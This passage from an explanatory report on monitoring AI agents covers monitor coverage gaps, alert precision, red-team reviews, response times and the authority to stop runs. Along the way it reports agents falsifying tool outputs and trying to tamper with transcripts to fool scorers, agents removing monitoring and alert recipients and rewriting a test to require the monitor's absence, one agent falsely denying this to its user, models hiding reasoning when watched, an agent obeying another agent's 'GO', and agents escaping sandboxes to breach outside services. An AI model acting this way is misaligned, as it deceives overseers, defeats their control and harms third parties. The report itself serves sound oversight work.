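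OpenAI's statement covers the attempts it observed when it reviewed past training and evaluation runs. If its monitors read the same transcripts that it gave to Wijk and colleagues, they would have read some false outputs, and the statement would be wrong on its plainest reading. It could still be true if the monitors use a different record, or if OpenAI meant that no agent had edited a log after the software stored it. The transcripts accurately recorded what the model wrote and received, even where the outputs it received misreported what the machine had done. OpenAI doesn't explain, and Wijk and colleagues did not see its report before publication and were not asked to check its claims.

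The explanation about stored logs seems the most likely, but a false tool output can mislead a live monitor even if nobody changes the file afterwards. A system-level record would help because it shows what the machine actually ran, and any mismatch with the transcript is itself a reason for an alert.

Comparing the two records live requires accurate times in both. The transcripts that Wijk and colleagues received had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The team had to reconstruct those times and check its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

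Most of the transcripts were also missing a small part of the agent's activity, partly because of container resets, which return a sandbox to an earlier state. Some agents tried to cause a reset to erase evidence against them. Wijk and colleagues found no sign that this worked, but note that a successful reset could have erased the evidence that it happened. A monitor that copies each action out of the sandbox as it happens would still have the record after a reset.

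The agents made little effort to hide these plans from people and seemed unconcerned that anyone might read their reasoning. At least 20 per cent of them expressed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and where they gave a reason, it was always to fool the automated scorer.

### Agents that switched off monitoring

OpenAI disclosed on 20 October 2026 that two of its agents had weakened monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* dates the cases to 3 and 6 October. Both happened during ordinary programming work.

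In the 3 October case, a researcher asked an agent running GPT-6.1 Sol to build evaluation tasks from employee feedback on Slack, a workplace messaging service, and told it not to post anything there. Smartmania's *Agent OpenAI vyhodil z kódu bezpečnostní monitoring* reports that 82 messages later, while repairing the software, the agent also applied this rule to automatic safety alerts. A subordinate agent had warned against silencing the alerts, but then followed the first agent's orders and emptied their recipient list. The monitor kept recording its findings but alerted no one.

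In the case of 6 October, GPT-6 Astra had to copy a method from existing code that didn't use the monitor. Another agent had told Astra never to disable monitoring. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) describes how Astra loosened this requirement to "as appropriate" when it passed the job to a subordinate agent, and both then read the new wording as permission to remove the monitor. They also replaced a test that required the monitor with one that required its absence. When the user asked Astra whether it had removed the monitor, it said no.

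OpenAI's agents changed monitoring in software they were working on. The headline of The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) goes too far if readers take it to mean that the agents disabled the system monitoring them. Smartmania explains that Codex's monitor runs in the service that processes the model's requests, which the agent can't reach. OpenAI has also seen several agents, while still monitored themselves, launch new workloads with monitoring turned off.

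OpenAI has no satisfying explanation. It has suggested harmless over-persistence as a possible cause and is also developing tests for a tendency to evade monitoring. The false denial makes the Astra case harder to dismiss as a misunderstanding, although an agent can misreport its work without intending to deceive.

An agent should not be able to edit the monitor, the list of people who receive its alerts or the test that checks for its presence. Tampering is more likely to go unnoticed in evaluations than in Codex because OpenAI doesn't require monitoring for weaker models, such as GPT-6 Luna, so a missing monitor can look like a permitted setting. OpenAI plans to require a written safety justification for each category of workload and to terminate any workload that doesn't meet this requirement. It has also told the model that reviews Codex tool calls to block attempts to disable monitoring.

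### Why written reasoning is becoming weaker evidence

OpenAI uses "monitorability" to mean how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is more monitorable than one that leaves it out. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra reports a "substantial decrease" in the monitorability of the model's chain of thought compared with previous models.

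OpenAI has released tests for this property, along with a metric called g-mean². The metric is the share of relevant cases that a monitor flags, multiplied by the share of other cases that it doesn't flag, so a monitor that flags everything scores zero. A monitor that flags 80 per cent of the relevant cases and 10 per cent of the others scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

Some of the decline may come from Astra's ability to reason without writing its reasoning down. Transformer reports that AISI found Astra could solve mathematical problems that would take a human expert about half an hour without any written reasoning, which put it an order of magnitude ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. An agent with this ability could plan at least part of an attack without writing anything for a monitor to read.

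Astra also has more control over what it writes. When researchers told models to answer one question while reasoning about something else, only Astra succeeded. Transformer also reports that Astra can manipulate its reasoning to hide incriminating information, and seems more likely to do so when it suspects that someone is watching. The instructed test shows only that Astra can mislead a reader. Its apparent tendency to hide information when it suspects it is being watched is more worrying, because monitors operate in that situation.

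These findings affect how to interpret OpenAI's evidence that Astra behaves better than Sol. OpenAI reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. If a monitor that reads reasoning produced those flags, the drop could mean that Astra misbehaved less, revealed less, or both. Separating these explanations requires checking what the agents did without relying on what they wrote.

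Training can make a model's reasoning a less reliable guide to its behaviour. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI has seen agents continue to exploit flaws in their rewards while hiding this in their reasoning. To avoid encouraging concealment, OpenAI leaves the reward unchanged when a training example triggers a monitor, and keeps the example in the training data. The drawback is that a model may still be rewarded for behaviour the monitor has flagged.

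Companies have accidentally broken this separation. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* explains that AI graders had access to the reasoning of several OpenAI models during parts of those models' training, and that Anthropic had made the same mistake. Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences. Even so, an evaluator who relies on a model's reasoning should ask the developer whether any grader saw it during training.

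An agent's reasoning is still worth collecting, because some agents reveal misconduct in it. But for models like Astra, a blank or harmless chain of thought should do very little to reduce the suspicion raised by a network record.

### Silent monitoring

Lu's silent monitor keeps its findings from the agent so that they don't change the agent's behaviour. It never questions the agent, changes the agent's inputs or rewards, or writes its findings where the agent can read them. The findings go separately to the human evaluators. Lu would also keep them from AI agents that help run the evaluation, since those may behave unsafely too.

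OpenAI acknowledges that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. The direction of this effect is hard to predict. In a study OpenAI describes, models that often reasoned about how someone would grade or monitor them respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what one might expect. The difference seems to depend partly on what a model believes the test is measuring.

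Silent monitoring can't make an agent believe that nobody is watching. Lu accepts that the agent may realize it is being watched, and that containment has to hold even if it does. With this method, the tester also can't correct the agent during the run. Silent monitoring is incompatible with blocking review, though a tester can use blocking review for the few actions that could harm outsiders and monitor the rest silently. The agent would then learn those limits from refusals, but not what else the monitor had noticed.

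Stopping a run can also reveal information to other agents. In July, agents on OpenAI's message board built automated systems to report waves of container resets to one another. Agents that share a channel could similarly track stopped runs and work out what triggered the monitor, which is another reason to pause the whole group at once.

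## Missed events, false alarms and how a monitor is tested

An evaluation can have a monitor and still let a serious event run its course. There are four possible reasons:

1. The monitor did not cover the run, or the part of it in which the event happened.
2. The monitor covered the run, but its data did not show the event.
3. The data showed the event, but the monitor classed it as harmless.
4. The monitor raised an alert, but a person dismissed it.

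Small weaknesses add up because coverage, data, judgement and human response all have to work. If each works nine times in ten and they fail independently, all four work about 66 per cent of the time (0.9⁴). A developer could truthfully report that its monitor recognises 90 per cent of attacks and still miss about a third of real ones.

### Runs the monitor did not cover

OpenAI had reportedly put its unmonitored traffic below 0.1 per cent. But its chain-of-thought monitors did not run on the cyber evaluations that led to the attack on Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The monitors covered many of its frontier training runs and most internal coding by agents. Reuters reported, in an account relayed by The Decoder, that models under evaluation ran on a separate system that OpenAI did not monitor by default.

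The reported share of uncovered traffic can be tiny despite a gap this serious if evaluations make up very little of the traffic, or if the figure left them out. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the workloads it judged riskiest and had not applied it to every run with tools. That is a sensible use of a limited budget only if the risk ranking is right, and a hacking test with the safeguards off should have ranked near the top.

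A monitor's average coverage across all runs can be high even if it leaves out most serious events. Suppose a hypothetical company has 99,900 coding sessions and 100 hacking runs. Serious events occur in one in 100,000 coding sessions and in 8 per cent of hacking runs, the latter being close to the rate in AISI's July tests. The company should therefore expect about one event among the coding sessions and eight among the hacking runs. If its monitor covers every coding session and no hacking runs, it covers 99.9 per cent of all runs but only about 11 per cent of the events.

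*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) gives the best outside estimate of OpenAI's monitoring coverage. For three weeks from 21 July, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research examined the monitoring system as it stood on that date. *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI’s Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) reports that 99.2 per cent of internal Codex traffic was eligible for monitoring. For other agent traffic from models at least as strong as GPT-5.5, the estimate was roughly 75 to 94 per cent, with substantial uncertainty in both directions. The system did not cover reinforcement learning runs when the exercise began, but OpenAI says it was already monitoring many of them, perhaps with separate tools.

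From May to July, the monitor probably skipped about 10 per cent of eligible Codex traffic because it did not run when an agent condensed its earlier work to free up space. Allowing for that gap, even in the best-covered category it examined about 89 per cent of Codex traffic (0.992 × 0.9).

A developer can't find such gaps in the monitor's log, because activity that never reached the monitor has no entry there. METR therefore recommends counting everything the models produce and comparing the total with the log. It also recommends requiring explicit approval for unmonitored requests. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, recommends that companies publish coverage separately for each type of deployment. In the invented example, that would mean publishing two figures, 100 per cent and zero, instead of 99.9 per cent.

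OpenAI says it now monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. For other models that it rates above GPT-5.5 Thinking, it monitors most workloads, which could still leave out a small group of dangerous ones. A version of the system also monitors some outside use of models above OpenAI's critical cyber threshold, but only use that goes through one of the company's two main programming interfaces. An outside tester would have to check which interface its agents use before relying on OpenAI's monitor.

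### Events the data did not show or the monitor misjudged

Cross reports that OpenAI's monitor receives everything the agent sees, with minor exceptions. But an agent's view of a run can differ from what the machine did, as the falsified tool calls in July showed. Rein and Kaufman's exercise also found an exploit that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's recent actions from the monitor.

OpenAI reports that the monitor failed with an error on fewer than 0.2 per cent of requests. Random errors at that rate would hardly matter in a long run, since the monitor would have other chances to detect a problem. Errors would matter much more if an agent could choose when to cause them.

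An AI monitor may accept a bad justification even when it has complete data. Wijk said the AI models that analysed the July transcripts were "very credulous" towards the agents' reasoning, according to *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* in The Indian Express.

OpenAI describes an agent that was about to run code on Hugging Face's systems but paused because it recognised that nobody had authorised this. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated the post as authorisation and carried on. A monitor that read only the latest part of the transcript might also have taken "GO" for permission. The scope statement should therefore name the people who can authorise a change, so that the monitor can disregard permission from anyone else.

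The choice of reviewing model also affects judgement. OpenAI found that monitors using GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than those using Terra or Luna, two other models in the same family. It acknowledges that the comparison favoured Sol because it had written the monitoring instructions for that model. A tester who switches to a cheaper reviewing model should rewrite the instructions for it before attributing a drop in recall to the model.

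After a monitor misses an event, the tester can rerun it on the stored records. If it now raises an alert, the likely cause is that the monitor never covered the original run or that its alert never reached anyone. If it again raises no alert, someone has to read the records to learn whether they lacked the evidence or the monitor misclassified it. These checks would not have explained what happened after the 27 June alert at OpenAI, which was correct and reached people who let the run continue.

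### Precision when real events are rare

People are more likely to dismiss alerts if most of them are wrong, and that depends on how common real events are as well as on the monitor. Three quantities describe a monitor's errors:

- Recall, *r*, is the share of runs with a real event in which the monitor raises an alert.
- The false-alarm rate, *f*, is the share of runs without a real event in which it raises one anyway.
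- Precision is the share of alerts that are correct.

If *p* is the share of all runs that contain a real event, correct alerts make up *rp* of all runs and false alarms make up *f*(1 − *p*). So

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

Suppose the monitor catches nine events in ten (*r* = 0.9) and raises a false alarm in one ordinary run in 1,000 (*f* = 0.001). These values are assumptions, not measurements of any real monitor. The table applies them to Anthropic's review and AISI's July tests.

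| Test runs | Runs with a real event | Expected correct alerts | Expected false alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, about 141,000 runs, counting one per organisation | 3 | 2.7 | 141 | 1.9% |
| Anthropic, about 141,000 runs, counting every affected run | 6 | 5.4 | 141 | 3.7% |
| AISI, 122 runs | 10 | 9 | 0.1 | 98.8% |

The right count for Anthropic is six, because the formula counts runs rather than affected organisations, and four of the six runs affected the same organisation. With either count, at least 96 of every 100 alerts would be false. At AISI, the same monitor's alerts would almost never be false.

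The true precision at Anthropic would probably be somewhat higher. Its review counted only break-ins at real organisations, but a live monitor should also detect probing, tampering and cheating, which are presumably more common. Some of the 141 "false" alarms might have been for such events, or for break-ins that Anthropic's reviewers missed.

How much low precision matters depends on what an alert triggers. If an alert only ended the run, 141 false alarms would needlessly end one run in 1,000, a small loss compared with the benefit of stopping five break-ins. If a person had to investigate each alert, they would look at about 26 false alarms for every real event and might start to expect the next alert to be false too. OpenAI says false alarms prevent it from paging staff around the clock for every workload.

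For half of the alerts to be correct at Anthropic's event rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 26,000 runs. To demonstrate that rate, a tester would need about 78,000 ordinary runs without a false alarm, because the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (at 95 per cent confidence) after *n* ordinary runs with no false alarms.

A false-alarm rate also means little unless the developer states whether it is per check or per run. A live monitor checks a long run many times. If its false-alarm rate were 0.001 per check, and the checks were independent, a run with 100 checks would have a 9.5 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. Of 141,000 such runs, about 13,400 would have at least one.

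A second reviewer can remove most false alarms, which is one reason for OpenAI's layered pipeline. Suppose it dismisses 99 per cent of the false alarms in Anthropic's case but also 10 per cent of the correct alerts. About 1.4 false alarms and 4.9 correct alerts would remain, raising precision from under 4 per cent to 78 per cent but lowering recall from 90 to 81 per cent. The extra misses are hard to notice because they never reach a person.

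### Four ways to test a monitor

To test a monitor, developers can run it on invented transcripts or records of past incidents, plant events in live runs, or let outsiders examine the whole system. Each method can reveal different reasons why a monitor misses events.

| Test | Gaps in coverage | Missing data | Poor judgement | Dismissed alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed transcripts | No | No | Yes | Only if the alerts go to the usual reviewers |
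| Replayed incident | No | Partly, if other records exist to compare | Yes, for that kind of incident | No |
| Planted event in a live run | Yes, in the workload chosen | Yes | Yes | Yes, if responders don't know it is a test |
| Outside assessment | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the assessors may stage attacks | Yes, if they can see past alerts and decisions |

Researchers can test a monitor on constructed transcripts. They write or generate a transcript in which an agent does something harmful, then check whether the monitor flags it. They can make hundreds cheaply, and they know the right answer for each. If a monitor flags 90 of 100, its recall for attacks of that kind is probably between about 84 and 96 per cent.

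GovAI finds that what Anthropic and OpenAI have published about such tests isn't enough for outsiders to judge their monitoring. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag constructed attacks, but not how many of those attacks later filters pass on to a human reviewer. In the example of the second reviewer, those two figures are 90 and 81 per cent. OpenAI has reported that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged, which proves little if employees notice only obvious misconduct. In October OpenAI described testing its monitors with recorded incidents, simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts, but gave no detection rates.

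GovAI wants companies to publish coverage by type of deployment, the share of constructed attacks that reach human review, the share of those that reviewers escalate, and the time between an attack and its detection. These measures are for offline monitoring, which examines actions after they happen, so a slow detection may still be useful. But an alert from a live monitor should count as a miss if it arrives after the run has ended.

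GovAI also asks that constructed attacks resemble those a company might really face, which is difficult in hacking tests. Several of the 2026 incidents began with an agent looking for a missing file or struggling with a faulty task, and became attacks only after many steps. A short transcript that states a malicious plan at the start would be much easier to catch.

**Planted events.** A tester can instead arrange a harmless violation during a live run, for example by having a program in the sandbox contact an outside address that the tester owns. This tests the sensors, the monitor and the responders together. If the responders act correctly on 30 planted events in a row, the whole chain probably handles at least 90 per cent of events of that kind correctly.

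A scripted connection lacks the reasoning and long history of a real agent's attack, so it tests the sensors better than it tests an AI reviewer's judgement. Such tests can also do harm if staff learn to assume that an alert is probably a drill. The tester should record each planted event in advance and reveal it only after the responders have decided what to do.

**Outside assessment.** METR (2026) describes how, in March, Rein spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems. He found several new vulnerabilities, but none severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's risk report. The exercise also produced transcripts containing covert attacks, which developers can reuse as test material.

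At OpenAI, the two researchers had access to the company's code, the monitor's instructions and about a dozen staff. They mainly asked how much agent activity the monitor examined and whether agents could disable it. Those were sensible questions to start with after July, but the exercise produced no public figure for recall.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive details. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* notes that, unlike in some earlier evaluations, the assessors could not independently disclose what was removed. OpenAI at first said it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards. METR corrected its summary on 29 October because one fix was still in progress. METR has not verified the other fixes.

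In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) propose a more permanent arrangement, in which independent evaluators would have access similar to an employee's and would normally work at the developer's offices. They would check whether monitors cover the agent activity that matters, whether they reliably flag harmful behaviour, and whether people review and escalate the flags properly. The assessment would run continuously because monitoring systems change quickly. OpenAI was already expanding its system while Rein and Kaufman were testing it, so their findings describe an older version.

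The evaluators would publish detailed reports at least every three months. Developers could remove sensitive information but not findings they disliked, and the evaluators would state whether any removal affected the conclusions. Unresolved serious problems would go to the board or another oversight body. Charnock and colleagues accept that outside evaluators would learn trade secrets and take up staff time, and suggest supervising them and limiting their moves to competitors. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to hosting broadly similar assessments.

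These terms would fix the main weaknesses of the OpenAI exercise. They would work best if the evaluators could also plant events without warning the responders, since evaluators can learn little from interviews and documents about how people respond to a real alert at night.

### OpenAI's replay of the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI has also tested its current monitors on the recorded activity from July. According to Business Today, they alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face.

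The warning time depends on which escape it is measured from, because OpenAI's technical report lists internet access on both 8 and 9 July. An alert 30 minutes after the first connection on 8 July would have come 76 hours before the breach, which began at 04:38 UTC on 11 July. That is more than three days, so the stated lead of "more than 30 hours" probably counts from the access on 9 July.

Counting back 30 hours from the breach gives 22:38 on 9 July, which fits the other escape, when an agent got past OpenAI's network controls late that day. If OpenAI instead dates the breach to an agent's first command on Hugging Face's servers, at 16:07 on 11 July, the alert would have come shortly before 10:07 on 10 July, when it was still night in California. Judging from these times, the count most likely starts with the escape of 9 July.

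The later starting point makes the result less impressive. By then, agents had been using the internet for nearly two days, and either the monitors missed this or the replay did not include those runs. The agents had also affected other outside parties. At 08:30 on 9 July, an agent was already running code inside an application that a customer hosted on Modal, a cloud computing service. That evening, agents used leaked credentials to upload material to a second outside service.

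An alert late on 9 July would have been too late for both. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* quotes OpenAI as believing that responders could have stepped in "well before our models were able to access external services". That is plausible for Hugging Face, but it conflicts with OpenAI's timeline for the others unless time is counted from 8 July.

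The replay shows that the July records contained enough evidence for an AI monitor to recognise the problem, so the failure at that stage was mainly a gap in coverage. It also suggests that the new system can process this kind of activity quickly.

The replay is much weaker evidence about the next incident. During its investigation, OpenAI used hindsight to improve its monitor's recall for the kinds of behaviour that had occurred. If the monitors in the replay included those improvements, OpenAI tested them partly on material it had used to design them. The July agents also wrote openly about deceiving the scorer, and a less readable model such as Astra might not.

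Replaying an incident doesn't measure the false-alarm rate either, because a monitor that raised an alert in every run would also have passed. OpenAI could measure it by replaying ordinary ExploitGym runs from the same week. It also has harder cases, in which several agents read about the attack on the message board and refused to take part. One called the others "clearly unethical". A good monitor should flag the board but distinguish these agents from the attackers.

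Nor can a replay show whether people would have stopped the run after the alert.

A fairer test would be to freeze the monitor and then run it on incidents its designers had never seen, such as those in transcripts from another developer's agents. OpenAI came closest to this in the September training run, when a model reached the internet through DNS. The monitors flagged it in real time, within 15 minutes, and OpenAI had no chance to tune them on that event beforehand. But this is only one success, and OpenAI can't report events it didn't find.

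## Response times, staffing and the authority to stop a run

When a model in an OpenAI training run reached the internet in September 2026, a monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, but staff took about two and a half hours more to stop the run. A tester therefore needs to measure the whole response, from the unwanted action to the moment it can no longer continue:

response time = detection + notification + human judgement + shutdown

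Detection ends when the monitor raises an alert. Notification ends when someone who can act on the alert starts to examine it. Judgement ends with a decision, and shutdown ends when the agent and everything it started have stopped.

### The September DNS incident

The incident happened on Sunday 20 September. The model was working on an information-search task without permission to use the internet, and found that it could reach a public chatbot through DNS. Business Today reports that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes after the monitor raised it.

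An automatic system should then have ended the run, but it failed. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the run was "manually stopped two and a half hours later when this was resolved". If those two and a half hours began when the review did, the whole response took up to 168 minutes, including 150 for judgement and shutdown.

OpenAI's wording doesn't make clear whether the decision or the shutdown was slow. Staff may have decided quickly and then struggled with the broken shutdown system. Or they may have let the run continue to study it, since Business Today presents the early alert as a chance to investigate while training was still under way. That would have been risky unless they had already closed the route to the internet.

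Forkast also reports, without quoting OpenAI, that a later review found the monitor hadn't flagged other attempts to use the same route. If this is right, the 15-minute figure applies only to the attempt OpenAI caught at the time.

OpenAI afterwards added two independent controls, either of which would have blocked the connection, and paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days, according to The Tribune. Forkast says OpenAI also planned to start new training runs to remove the model's tendency to misbehave. Stopping a run slowly can be especially harmful in training, because the model may keep learning from the behaviour until it stops. An evaluation doesn't normally change the model, but it needs the same kind of alert, responder and shutdown tool.

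### OpenAI's rules of August 2026

OpenAI published new response rules 25 days before the incident. It aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after a monitor identifies concerning activity. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and the people paged may end the experiment. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also building a system to terminate evaluations automatically if nobody answers a page within an unspecified "short period of time".

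| Part of the response | August rules | September incident |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | No limit stated | Within 15 minutes |
| Notification | Goal of 30 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Judgement | 30 minutes from the page | About 2 hours 30 minutes, including shutdown |
| Shutdown | No limit stated | Included in the figure above |

OpenAI gives the violation of a critical security boundary as an example of an alert of the highest severity, and a model reaching the internet from a closed environment seems to qualify. Because the alert was correct, staff could not have shown it to be false and should have paused the run within half an hour. Either they didn't apply the rule, or they had no working way to pause the run.

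The pause rule is still a considerable improvement. It would have required the on-call staff who let the run continue on 27 June to have evidence that the alert was false, and what they had found suggested it was real. The rule also gives a tired or uncertain responder a clear default.

Automatic termination would stop a run when the responder is asleep or the page doesn't arrive. OpenAI eventually wants fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems. The September failure is a reason to test such a system regularly and to give staff an independent way to stop a run.

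### What a delay allows

The attack on Hugging Face gives a rough idea of how much agents can do while people deliberate. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, gives its length as roughly four and a half days, and Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions. The average rate was therefore

17,600 / (4.5 × 24) ≈ 163 actions an hour.

An hour's delay at that rate allows about 163 more actions. Waiting five and a half hours, as OpenAI did between its 19 July alert and its first steps to stop the runs, would allow about 900. Control Room, the shutdown system OpenAI introduced in November, should take no more than 35 seconds, enough time for one or two actions.

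The average is a poor guide to harm, because most actions in an attack achieve nothing and a few achieve a great deal. OpenAI's timeline for 11 July shows how quickly the important ones can follow one another. By 03:12 UTC, an agent had prepared the file it would use against Hugging Face. At 04:38 a Hugging Face server returned internal data, and by 05:04 agents had posted working credentials on their message board.

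Suppose a monitor had flagged the file at 03:12 and staff had then taken the full hour that the August rules allow, 30 minutes for notification and 30 for judgement. They would have reached a decision at 04:12, which was 26 minutes before any data left Hugging Face. But a monitor that checked the transcript every 30 minutes, the interval OpenAI is working towards, might not have flagged the file until 03:42. Staff would then have reached a decision at 04:42, four minutes after data began to leave.

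In reality there were several days of earlier warnings, and a page should take much less than 30 minutes. Even so, time limits that sound strict for people can be too long for agents. Participants at a NIST workshop on AI incidents also warned that agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

### Reviewing actions before, during or after a run

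A tester can shorten the response by reviewing an action before the agent carries it out, but that slows the test.

| Method | What it can still prevent | What it costs the test |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking review | The action itself, if the reviewer recognises the problem | A delay before each reviewed action, and refusals that may change the agent's behaviour |
| Alert within minutes | The agent's next steps, and similar events in other current runs | Interruptions from false alarms, and staff on call at all hours |
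| Post-run review | A repeat in later runs, and further use of credentials the agent stole | No interruption, but storage and staff time afterwards |

How much blocking review delays a run depends mainly on who reviews and how often. If an agent makes 1,000 tool calls, an AI reviewer that takes five seconds over each would add about 83 minutes, while a person who takes two minutes over each would add more than 33 hours. Lu recommends using several reviewers because one may overlook a consequence outside its expertise, but accepts that this takes more time and computing power. Several reviewers can also make the same mistake, so their agreement doesn't prove that an action is safe.

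Reviewing only selected calls, as OpenAI's coding product does in its "auto-review" mode, reduces the delay. In preliminary experiments on runs from the July incident, OpenAI found that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI doesn't say how many legitimate actions auto-review would also have flagged. In a hacking test it could flag many, and each flag would delay the agent.

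The choice of method should depend on how quickly an action causes harm and whether anyone can reverse it. The malicious package that Claude published on PyPI reached 15 systems in about an hour. Blocking review could have prevented all of those installations and an alert might have prevented some, but post-run review would have been too late to prevent any. An agent that starts scanning an internal package server usually has more work to do before it can harm anyone, so an alert within minutes may be enough. Post-run review is still useful in both cases because it can find what the faster methods missed.

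Lu adds that testers must decide in advance which situations require stopping a run before reviewers agree. If an agent is already changing a stranger's system, testers can stop the run first and get a second opinion afterward.

### How many people a monitor needs

Four OpenAI alerts described earlier, on 27 June, 5 July, 19 July and 20 September 2026, all came on weekends. The 19 July alert arrived at 12:03 UTC, shortly after five on a Sunday morning in California. Four cases can't establish a pattern, but a 40-hour working week covers less than a quarter of the 168 hours a week in which an agent can be active.

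Filling one post at all hours takes

168 / 40 = 4.2 people

before leave, illness and training. If each person is available for 44 weeks of the year, the figure rises to about five. Half an hour's overlap at the end of each eight-hour shift, so that one responder can brief the next, adds another 10.5 hours a week and brings it to about 5.3. Two responders on every shift would take between ten and eleven people.

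Having staff on call from home costs less than having them watch a screen, and may be enough for rare alerts. But a sleeping responder needs time to wake up, log in and understand the test, and under OpenAI's rules that time counts toward the 30 minutes.

Dismissing false alarms can take little time. The calculation based on Anthropic's 141,000 runs assumed a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, which gives 141 false alarms. At 20 minutes each, they would take 47 hours to dismiss, or less than an hour a week if spread over a year. A tester with so few alerts would need staff mainly so that someone is available to respond to a real one.

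The same monitor could overwhelm its staff if the false-alarm rate applied to each check instead of each run. With 100 checks per run, about 13,400 runs would have at least one false alarm. Spending 20 minutes on each of those runs would take about 4,470 hours, or 112 working weeks.

Alerts also tend to arrive together, since one fault can affect many agents at once. Suppose one responder needs 20 minutes to check each alert and must pause the run if the alert isn't dismissed within 30 minutes. If two alerts arrive less than ten minutes apart, the responder can't finish checking the second in time and has to pause that run, even if the alert is false. Grouping alerts that share a cause would help, as would pausing all the affected runs first and then working through the alerts.

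Companies don't usually publish how many people watch their evaluations. Anthropic has reportedly moved about 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, but they may be repairing software, protecting customers' data or keeping services running rather than monitoring agents. Even all 150 would fill only about 35 monitoring posts around the clock. After July, OpenAI also redirected staff to security, safety and alignment, without saying how many now answer alerts.

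### The skills a responder needs

Someone with security training can trace a connection, work out which accounts an agent controls and cut off its access. Alignment researchers study why models depart from what people intended, so they are more likely to recognise when an agent is trying to deceive its scorer or cooperate with other agents. The people who designed the evaluation know what the task allows, whether it can be solved and which parts of the network are part of the task.

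Any one of these groups can misread an alert that the others would understand. A security specialist may see a network scan in a hacking test and conclude that the agent is doing its job. An alignment researcher may notice agents leaving each other notes but not realise that the server holding them has a route to the internet. The evaluation's designers know the notes aren't part of the task, but they want the test to finish and may accept a harmless explanation too readily.

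OpenAI's response to the July outage went wrong in roughly this way. Responders treated the incident as a security breach, when it also involved cooperation between agents. OpenAI has since acknowledged that such behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. It plans to specify which teams must take part in a response, from alignment, safety, security and post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour. OpenAI said in October that its highest-priority alerts now go to both security and training teams.

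Keeping a specialist from each of three fields on duty at all hours would take more than 12 people, before allowing for leave, which a small institute may not be able to afford. Instead, one trained responder with authority to pause the run could be on duty, with the specialists on call. The responder would only need to recognise that the behaviour meets a written condition for pausing, and could do so without fully understanding it. The specialists could then examine the run while the agents are paused.

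Staff also need practice. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) recommends drills covering detection, response, recovery and reporting. A drill should end only when a test job has stopped and someone has checked that nothing is still running. A drill that ended when the responder said "stop" would not have revealed the fault in September.

### Who may stop a run

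After July, OpenAI promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. It also plans to decide who may isolate systems, impose containment measures and coordinate notices to affected parties. These decisions should not all need the same level of approval. Stopping a run should need less than restarting one, because a needless pause loses some time, while a mistaken restart can put the same agents back on the same faulty network.

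A simple calculation shows why a responder should be able to pause a run on weak evidence. Let *p* be the probability that an alert is correct, *H* the harm a pause would prevent, and *C* the cost of a needless pause. Pausing is the better choice on average if

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*.

In the Anthropic example, only about 3.7 per cent of alerts were correct. Pausing would still be worthwhile if it prevented more than 26 times as much harm as a needless pause causes. Stopping one evaluation for an hour is much less disruptive than an incident like July's, after which OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models and held back its largest planned training run. The case for pausing is weaker if a pause destroys days of work or if most alerts concern minor cheating. Testers can strengthen it by building software that saves a run's state and lets it resume.

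Authority to continue a run after a serious alert should be harder to obtain than authority to stop one. The Vanguard USA reports that NIST, NSA and CISA recommend starting or resuming runs only if senior leaders are satisfied with the level of risk. Their approval is a useful check, but senior leaders also set release dates. OpenAI's executives reportedly cited release dates when employees warned them about poor monitoring. At least one person who approves a restart should therefore have no responsibility for the release schedule.

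OpenAI has two bodies that could provide some independence. Its Safety Advisory Group, a group of internal safety leaders, assesses models and safeguards and advises management. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the company's safety practices. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it moves from internal use to release. *Managing frontier AI risk* says these two bodies may review or oversee the decisions. Neither is suited to responding to alerts at night, but both could examine a proposal to restart a run after a serious incident.

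### Written stopping conditions

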